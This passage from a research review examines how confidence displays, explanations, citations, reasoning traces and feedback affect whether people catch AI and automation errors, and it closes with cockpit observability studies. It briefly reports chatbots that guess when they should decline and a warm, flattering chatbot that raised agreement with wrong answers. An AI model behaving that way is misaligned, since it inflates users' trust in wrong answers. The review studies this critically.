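Most of the detailed results above come from students or people with a few hours' training, whereas van de Merwe tested a collision-avoidance display on 34 navigators. Van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to decide what the display should show, then developed the design in workshops with five. The display affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. According to the 2024 study, this experiment and others on soldiers, drivers and nuclear plant operators generally support a benefit for performance. Experts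 may find it easier to use a machine's reasons because they already know what matters in the situation. These displays were also closer to real work, so expertise may not fully explain the benefit.

The evidence is most consistent on workload. Neither Mercado and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues found that fuller displays increased it, and the students in the 2024 study reported a lower workload. The extra reading that worried Chen and colleagues may not have raised workload because some displays also did part of the users' work. The bar charts, for example, combined several adjustments into one score. People may also have avoided extra work by skipping some of the information, and a workload questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations.

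### How confidence displays change decisions

Some systems can show the operator how likely their advice is to be right without showing how they reached it. Chen and colleagues put this information in Level 3 of their model, but the 2024 study treats it separately because a probability reveals little about how a machine works. In principle, the probability could still help people decide when to rely on the machine and when to check its advice.

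The best-known favourable result comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped pilots to detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw a graph of its current confidence. Pilots with the graph had fewer stalls caused by ice, followed wrong advice less often, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

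In the 2024 study, by contrast, confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, whether or not the students also had the bar charts. About half the students saw a label describing the aid as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them these meant 90% and 60% confident, and set the aid to be correct at those rates.

The students did respond to the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice. They became more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong, although the researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt them to study the bar charts and find the mistake.

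The levels of confidence help to explain why the two experiments differ. Let p be the probability that a piece of advice is right, W the harm from accepting wrong advice, and R the harm from rejecting right advice. Someone with no other evidence should accept the advice if

p > W / (W + R)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, it is better to follow advice only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence ones, so pilots could use its confidence to decide whether to follow its advice. Some pilots routinely rejected all low-confidence advice. This worked well on the whole, although they also rejected some advice that was right.

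In the 2024 study, both confidence levels, 90% and 60%, were above the threshold. A student who accepted all the aid's advice would have been right in 150 of the 200 missions. One who accepted the highly confident advice and rejected the rest would have been right in 130. But if accepting wrong advice did twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold would be about 67%, and students would do better to reject the less confident advice. The usefulness of a confidence display therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the accuracy of the numbers.

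People may also make more use of the confidence a display shows when they are busy. The 2024 study cites experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people performed better with graded alarms than with simple ones. The graded alarms gave more information because they included an intermediate message, such as "potentially too high", while the simple ones could show only "ok" or "too high". Participants also had a second task, which may have left them less time to check each alarm. By contrast, Bartlett and McCarley found that showing an aid's certainty did not improve people's use of it when they judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. This was true whether the display gave a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

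### Whether the confidence is accurate

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers set how often the advice was right at each confidence label. Designers of real systems cannot do this, so an aid may show 90% confidence in cases where it is right only 60% of the time. A person who believes that number will trust the aid too much. A clearer display would make this worse, because more people would notice the wrong number and act on it.

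A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers as it works, but users usually see only the wording of its reply. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct, given after reading the answer and an explanation. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

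The researchers then changed the wording to express more or less certainty, depending on the models' internal probabilities. People's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' usual wording had therefore left out useful information in their internal probabilities. This approach works only if those probabilities are reasonably accurate, because the wording will reflect any errors in them.

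A model can also signal low confidence by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining.

Two models could each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and still differ widely in this share. Suppose one guesses on 60% of the other 40 questions and leaves the rest unanswered. It gives 24 wrong answers, so roughly 29% of all its answers are wrong. If the other guesses on only 5% of them, it gives two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total. Someone used to the more cautious model could reasonably treat any answer as probably correct. If they did the same with the other model, they would accept about 24 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

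## Why explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers, and what makes people check

An AI system can explain its answer as well as show its confidence. Experiments have often found that people who see explanations accept more of an AI's answers, including more of the wrong ones. Designers hope instead that users will read the reasons, notice when they are poor and reject the answer.

Suppose an AI tool flags an insurance claim as fraudulent and lists its reasons. The clerk handling the claim takes the presence of reasons as a sign of competence and expects fewer mistakes. Checking the file now seems less worthwhile, so the clerk accepts the verdict without opening the file. The clerk would have accepted a wrong verdict in the same way, because the clerk didn't consider what the reasons said.

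In signal detection theory, this clerk becomes more willing to accept advice (c falls) but no better at telling right advice from wrong (d' stays the same). If this account is correct, explanations should raise people's accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. An explanation with no information in it should also persuade people about as well as a real one.

### Explanations without content

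Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations that give no information. They took the idea from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing, 93% agreed.

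Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a phone app that recommended meals to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanation. Ten saw a real one, which mentioned the mother's personal details and the app's certainty. The other ten read that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Nobody in the group without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Trust ratings were similar for the two kinds of explanation, and mostly lower without one.

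With only ten people per group, this is weak evidence. If explanations had no effect, a gap as large as four against none would still occur about 9% of the time. The salad was also a defensible choice, because the mother wanted something else only if it would not affect her weight loss too much. Complying with the advice therefore did not necessarily mean accepting a mistake.

Other experiments found that a poor explanation can make people trust a system less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations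 than when it gave none.

The presence of an explanation isn't always enough to increase trust. People seem to look at the content, at least briefly, but they judge it by whether it sounds sensible, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, this made people trust the system too little. If a system's explanations always sounded sensible, people would trust it too much.

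### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Several early studies reported that explanations improved decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than its users, so anything that made them agree with it more often would look like an improvement. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time working alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers without reading anything.

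Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the test questions.

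On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation did not improve their accuracy (88%), and the same was true on the other two tasks.

The overall figures combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law test, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as the account predicts. But on the book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to see, so participants may have learned to rely on it less after noticing a few. About 30% of those who judged book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those who took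 the law test.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a display designed to prevent overreliance. It explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI's confidence was high, and also explained the alternative when confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can then find a better one, and some of these problems were hard for people too.

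### When more information hides the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found another way that transparency can keep people from correcting wrong answers. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Others used a black-box version, which gave the same predictions without showing how it reached them.

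Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the researchers included a few odd ones, such as an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. They wanted to know whether people who could see the model's formula would be better at correcting such errors.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula on the oddest apartments |
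|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing: this was the original design | People stayed closer to the model's inflated price |
| 2 | 750 | They scaled prices down to typical US levels | People again stayed closer to the inflated price |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the layout was unusual | Without the warning, people stayed closer to the inflated price; with it, there was no reliable difference |

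The one clear benefit of seeing a simple formula was that people got better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model than in a black box that used more information, but their estimates were equally close to both models' predictions. Excessive trust is therefore not a good explanation for the mistakes on the odd apartments.

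Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout. The success of the warning fits this explanation. They also considered anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they already have in mind. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before they saw it, and those who could see the formula were better at guessing high numbers. The fourth experiment left out this step and the effect remained, so anchoring on these guesses can't be the whole explanation.

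The same formula was very useful to the researchers, who looked for a weakness in it when they designed the odd apartments. They had plenty of time and wanted to make the model fail, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment. Showing a system's internals may therefore help an engineer find its errors in advance but distract a user from those errors later.

### Averages across many experiments

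The largest body of evidence concerns whether people and AI do better together than apart. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than the best of the two alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate.

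*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract their results and update this kind of estimate. In October 2026 it put the gap at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Because the two confidence intervals overlap widely, this is weak evidence that the problem has become worse. Outperforming both people alone and AI alone is also a demanding standard. A human-AI combination can miss it because people accept the AI's mistakes or because they overrule its correct answers, and the average does not show which happened.

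*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' estimate and offers a possible reason for the poor average. In experiments that gave participants explanations and also told them whether their decisions had been right, people with AI tended to do better than either alone. In experiments with explanations but no such feedback, they tended to do worse. That makes sense if people have to learn which explanations go with wrong answers. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that feedback caused the difference.

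### Explanations and citations from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so users probably see fewer of the nonsensical explanations that warned Nourani and colleagues' participants. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked factual claims. Those with help from ChatGPT worked faster than those who read Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they were less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no more accurate.

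Tone can have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that was either neutral or warm. The warm version gave the same answers but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" When the answers were wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one. For correct answers, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically reliable.

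Citations seem more promising because they give people something to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarises experiments with mixed results. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources don't support the claim. Seeing a citation can reassure people who never open the source, but it helps them catch a wrong answer only if someone opens it.

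In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always provided links, and participants could also use any other source. Many did, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Excluding AI tools, the chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the pages they opened. One reason may be that the researchers placed a web search button next to the chatbot. The experiment had no version without links, so it can't show whether the links reassured people who never clicked them.

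People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who consulted other AI tools were somewhat more accurate. This result may not hold for everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately picked questions with misleading search results. In one question, about which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, the answer was a particular tigress, but a hasty reader might choose the mosquito.

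Outside the laboratory, many chatbot answers contain no link that a user could open to check them. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The method for detecting mentions of authority produced false positives. A rough correction lowers the 32% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share of answers with a web address. Some answers may also have included links that the released records did not preserve.

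### Whether displayed reasoning helps people catch errors

Some language models also display a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A reader could in principle use the trace to find the step where the model went wrong. Even if the trace does not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, a false statement in it is still a clue that the answer may be wrong.

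The evidence that people use traces in this way is thin. Biswas and Lin compared replies that asked for evidence or confirmation with replies that disputed the answer, using one collection of chats that users had shared publicly and another from users who had agreed to have their conversations recorded. People who received an answer with a trace leaned towards disputing it in the first collection and towards asking for support in the second. The collections contained different models and users, so the traces may not have caused either pattern. The researchers also did not establish which answers were wrong, so the disputes don't show that users caught errors.

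Displayed reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make users better at spotting mistakes. The experiments on operator displays suggest that it would help most when the reason is short and conflicts with something the user already knows. In a trace of several pages, as in the apartment formula, the detail that matters may be there but easy to miss.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld (2023) gave the main reply to the pessimistic findings, arguing that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task from scratch. On this view, people who accept answers unchecked are often making a reasonable choice about how to spend their time, and an explanation that made checking easier would give them more reason to check.

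The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, D the chance that a check would catch and correct the mistake, W the harm from accepting a wrong answer, and C the verification cost, meaning the time and effort that the check takes. If C and W are in the same units, such as minutes, checking is worthwhile when

q × D × W > C

Suppose an AI tells a hiker which exit to take from a large hedge maze. It is wrong one time in five, and a wrong exit wastes 40 minutes of the hiker's time. Solving the maze without the AI would catch every mistake, which would save eight minutes on average (0.2 × 40), but it would take ten minutes, so the hiker should accept the advice. Now suppose the AI also draws its route on a map. The hiker can see in 20 seconds whether the route runs through a hedge, so checking is well worth the time.

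The drawn route might also impress the hiker, as the empty explanation impressed some of Eiband and colleagues' participants. Suppose it convinces the hiker that the AI is wrong only one time in 50. The expected saving falls to 48 seconds, which is still more than the 20 seconds the check takes. A check this quick can be worth making even when the hiker has a good deal of unjustified trust in the AI. Some arithmetic answers are also much quicker to check than to find. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works.

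In medical diagnosis, by contrast, an AI might classify a mole as harmless and highlight the parts of the photograph that influenced it most. A patient can look at the highlighted parts in a few seconds, but this reveals little about whether the mole is harmless, so in the inequality C is small but D is close to zero. The harm from a wrong diagnosis may still justify looking, but if looking catches only one mistake in 20, the other 19 remain. A biopsy would catch far more, but the highlighting doesn't make a biopsy any easier to do.

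Many explanations make some mistakes easier to catch but not others. If an AI summarises a contract and quotes the clause behind each point, a reader can quickly confirm that the clauses exist, but must still read the whole contract to find out whether the summary left out an important one. The quotations could make the reader overconfident that nothing important is missing.

Several results fit this account. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. Of the 138 who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they had used them to check its reasoning. Such checking was especially rare on the law test (2%), where it meant working through a written argument instead of glancing at a few highlighted words. In the earlier experiments with uncrewed vehicles, people rejected more wrong advice when a stated reason was easy to check, but not when checking took several comparisons.

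The account does not explain why people who saw the apartment formula missed the problem more often, since noticing the three bathrooms took no more effort with the formula than without it. The inequality also assumes that people have a reasonable idea of q and D, which people with miscalibrated trust lack.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers should stop trying to build trust by explaining opaque systems after the fact. It proposes that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. Users would then have a sound estimate of q without having to understand the system. But they can't tell from a 95% accuracy rating whether a particular answer is among the 5% that are wrong, so users with a lot at stake would still need some way to check individual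 answers.

### Other ways to make people check

One way to get people to check an AI's answer is to interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making them give their own answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that it reduces overreliance, even when explanations are available. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this. When people had priced every apartment before they were shown the model, seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting it.

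Forcing people to pause adds effort to every answer, including the right ones. Suppose an office makes 200 decisions a day with an AI that is wrong in 5% of them. If a forced pause adds 30 seconds to each decision and catches four of the ten mistakes, the office spends 100 minutes a day, or 25 minutes for each mistake caught. That could be worthwhile for drug prescriptions but not for sorting email. A pause also gives people time to think but no new information, so it does little for someone who could not have judged the answer anyway.

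Another approach is to tell people when they trust a system too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with people who supervised simulated uncrewed vehicles. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make decisions more accurate, but a more transparent display in the same experiment did, and it also led to faster decisions and lower reported workload. A plausible reason is that a person who learns that their trust is too high still doesn't know which advice to reject.

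Designers can also disclose a system's known weaknesses. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to evaluate an AI that looked for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the AI's cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Before starting, each participant received one of five introductions. One of these showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the patient's skin had not changed.

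This disclosure was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. It had no such effect on their overall trust in the system. The set of cases people saw mattered much more than what they had read beforehand. Participants rated the predictions but did not have to act on them, so the experiment does not show whether disclosure would help anyone reject a wrong diagnosis.

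A general warning leaves users to work out when it applies. For example, "Blurred photographs can mislead this system" helps only if the user notices that a photograph is blurred. In the fourth apartment experiment, the warning appeared next to the odd apartments, and it removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Designers can give this kind of warning only for problems they know how to detect, and it would have to be rare enough that people keep reading it.

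People might also learn from experience which answers to check. Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases, but it did not. They had not given participants the true diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from. One of Bansal and colleagues' participants described following the AI at first, then giving up on it after two answers turned out to be wrong. This gives some support to the idea that explanations work better with feedback about outcomes, although giving up on an AI after two mistakes may be an overreaction.

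Correcting a system can cause a similar overreaction. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review the boxes that an AI had drawn around objects in photographs. People who had to adjust the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Their trust fell whether or not the system improved in response. Correction did not have this effect when the task was to choose the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Making people examine mistakes closely can therefore reduce excessive trust so far that they trust the system too little.

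### How often people check in practice

In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, users visibly questioned the chatbot's answer in 28.7% of their replies. They asked for a source or for confirmation ("Are you sure?"), disputed the answer, or offered a correction. In the other 71.3%, they carried on without visible objection.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often people check. The records do not show whether users clicked on a link, searched the web or asked a colleague, so someone who checked carefully and found nothing wrong would appear to have accepted the answer at once. The records also leave out users who never replied. On the other hand, asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check, because the question goes back to the system that may have made the mistake. An AI model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled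 as questioning the answer.

People report checking much more often than this. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. The most commonly checked items were factual content (68%) and numbers (52%). The two studies measured different things, since users may check an answer outside the chat or only when they are about to use it. People may also overstate how often they check because they know it is sensible.

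Yazan and colleagues' browser records avoid both problems, at least for one task. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They were more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief also led them to reject correct answers.

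The real share of people who never check is probably higher than 63 in 199, because participants had a search button in front of them and knew that the researchers were recording their browsing. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had not made a real effort. Some of those people may have been the clearest examples of overreliance.

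The chat logs show a milder version of the same pattern. In one in ten of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. This was more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. Users were much more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but mostly because some conversations had more questioning than others, not because of the order of the replies.

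It is less clear how far trust determines who checks. Pyae's survey found no detectable link between people's trust in chatbots and how often they said they checked (a correlation of 0.01). After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, still too weak to distinguish from zero. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. The experiment deserves more weight because it recorded what people did and measured trust with several questions instead of one, but it covers only one kind of task.

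People may also check less when they see colleagues skip checks. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who could do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it first. When the simulated people could see others accepting answers unchecked, fewer of them checked, and a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making other people's checks visible reversed the trend. Biswas built in the assumption that seeing others skip checks makes skipping more attractive, so the simulation shows what would follow from that influence but not how strong it is in a real office.

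## Why more autonomous machines need to be easier to observe

Most of the experiments on explanations asked people to accept or reject one answer at a time, but an autopilot acts continuously. Researchers who studied cockpits concluded that a machine that does more on its own must also show people more of what it is doing. Their argument starts with incidents in which the automation worked well for a long time.

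### Silent compensation

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how the autopilot kept correcting for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it suffered severe damage.

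Norman's other example of silent compensation ended better. A crew had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the flight engineer noticed that the fuel level in the number 3 tank was falling, even though he was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the lost weight.

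Norman imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. To the captain, the flying would have been just as automatic. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier. Norman therefore blames the lack of feedback rather than automation itself.

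However, this kind of autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, so the wheel had been turning slowly in front of the crew. Any of the three could have noticed it, but nobody did until the flight engineer had reported the fuel reading and left the cockpit. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer there missed the wheel too, even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal rerun is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can know about a cue and still miss it during normal work. In Woods and Sarter's later terms, the data were available but observability was low.

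Norman's comparison with a first officer is a thought experiment, and another of his cases shows that real colleagues can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while its captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead from a heart attack. The first officer had made nearly all the required calls and received no reply, which seemed normal because the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever replied. When captains pretended to be incapacitated in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the crash to show that people can lose track of a situation without any automation. It also means that his imagined first officer is a fair standard for designers only if we assume that the officer communicates readily.

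Norman argues that designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. An engineer who has to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished once it does so. Only the people who must take over when the device fails need to know how hard it is working.

The same loss can occur without anyone removing a display. Norman cites Zuboff's account of paper mill operators who used to walk the floor, where they could hear, smell and feel the process. After automation, they sat in a soundproof glass control room and watched meters. They had learned some of what they knew about the mill by doing the work, and the meters did not replace that knowledge.

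### The principle and what it asks of designers

Woods and Sarter heard similar stories from pilots and instructors in the 1990s. They describe some cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent" and difficult to direct when time was short. They studied automation surprises, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. The risk was greatest when the system acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

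More autonomous systems need to be easier to observe partly because they can act without an order from the operator. A pilot who has just ordered a descent knows why the aircraft is descending. If the system changes mode by itself in response to sensor data, the pilot has given no order that would explain the change and depends entirely on the display. Crews in Woods and Sarter's studies generally discovered such changes from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover.

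Woods and Sarter write that as machines gain autonomy, authority and complexity, there is "a concomitant need to increase observability". *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015) lists the belief that people can manage with the same feedback as before as one of the myths about autonomy. The principle rests on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions, which are good evidence that weak feedback causes trouble but don't measure how much extra autonomy a better display would make safe.

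Added feedback can still be poor feedback. An alarm with a single threshold, for example, often sounds too early or too late. Suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 30 degrees, and a fuel leak makes it add one degree every two minutes, so that it reaches its limit after an hour. An alarm set at 27 degrees would leave the crew only six minutes to respond. An alarm set at 3 degrees would leave them 54 minutes, but it would also sound in ordinary gusts, and the crew would soon want to switch it off. A graph of the wheel's position over the past half hour would show a steady climb that gusts don't produce, but a busy crew could overlook the graph, as they could the wheel itself.

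Woods and Sarter suggest feedback that grows stronger in stages as the automation has more difficulty or nears the end of its range. They also want displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. Norman thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for one known problem, such as a wheel that keeps turning. But the next problem would involve a different system, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build a monitor that would recognise trouble in general and mention it as tactfully as a colleague. He argued that automation should become either less intelligent or more intelligent. Greater capability could therefore be part of the solution, if some of it were used to keep people informed.

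Using automation to monitor other automation creates new problems. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises a new analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour and carried the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew found it even harder to recover. Woods concludes that people who monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation have new observability needs. A collection of incidents can't show how often such compensation prevents trouble, because successful cases seldom lead to a report.

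Christoffersen and Woods pair observability with directability because seeing a problem is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. For them, observability includes seeing what a machine will do next. They also argue that many systems work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. If so, a good safety record may be poor evidence of how observable the machine is.

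In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) add a third requirement, predictability, which Christoffersen and Woods had largely included under observability. A machine is predictable if people can rely on its likely actions when they plan their own. Johnson and colleagues derive such requirements from the way people and machines depend on each other. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer needs to see the way, but now needs a means of controlling where the dog leads. Handing a job to a machine similarly creates new jobs of following and steering it. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of the three qualities for the work at hand, and warn that too much information can do as much harm as too little.

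In a field study, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen observed more than 800 hours of work by scientists who used a distant robot to look for microorganisms in Chile's Atacama Desert. Li, Sun and Miller (2016) report in *Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action* that the team became less effective as the robot gained autonomy, mostly because the scientists could not follow its decisions and spent time discussing them instead of microorganisms. Stubbs and colleagues believed that the scientists could have resolved many problems if they had been able to watch the robot at work. This is plausible, but the study had no second team with a better view of the robot for comparison.

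### A partner that makes no mistakes

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) varied autonomy under controlled conditions, using a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each control one character, and together they collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players can't see each other, and they see only the blocks in the room they are in.

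The agent carried out every task efficiently, remembered everything it had seen and never made an error. The researchers wanted to rule out failures caused by trusting it too much. It reported when it had completed a task, and nothing else. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played the game at four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person orders | What the agent decides |
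|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing beyond how to carry out the combined action |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Where to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Where to search, which colour to go for, and whether to search or deliver |

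Johnson and colleagues expected that as the agent became more autonomous, it would take less work to manage but become more opaque, meaning that it would be harder to know what it was doing. They predicted that at some point the added opacity would cancel the benefit of the reduced work, so the highest level of autonomy would not give the best results.

At higher levels of autonomy, students ranked the agent as less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands, but they also ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and would do next.

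The effect on performance is much less certain. Average completion times followed the predicted pattern, with a loss at high autonomy, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Game times varied by roughly 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical mistake added perhaps 30. Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of the students. If all four levels were equally good and luck decided which was fastest, the expected figure would be 75%, which is only two students fewer in a group of 24.

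Coordination mistakes are better evidence. At level 4, the agent got in the person's way at doors far more often than at any other level. The two players also spent more time holding blocks of the same colour, so one of them was doing useless work. But the agent could choose a block for itself only at level 4, so the other levels offered little opportunity for that mistake. The numbers of lost blocks (five at level 4, three at level 1 and two at the other levels combined) are too small to add much.

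Fifteen of the 24 students thought the team had performed best at level 3, and only four chose level 4. Level 3 was also the level students most wanted to play again. Their reasons included "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control".

These results show that opacity can cause problems even when a machine deserves complete trust. The agent made no errors, so a student with perfectly calibrated trust would have relied on it for everything. That student would still have needed to know which block the agent was fetching to fetch a different one. Much of the case for observability in this literature is therefore that people need to see what a machine is doing so they can fit their own work around it or take over in time, which has nothing to do with calibrating trust.

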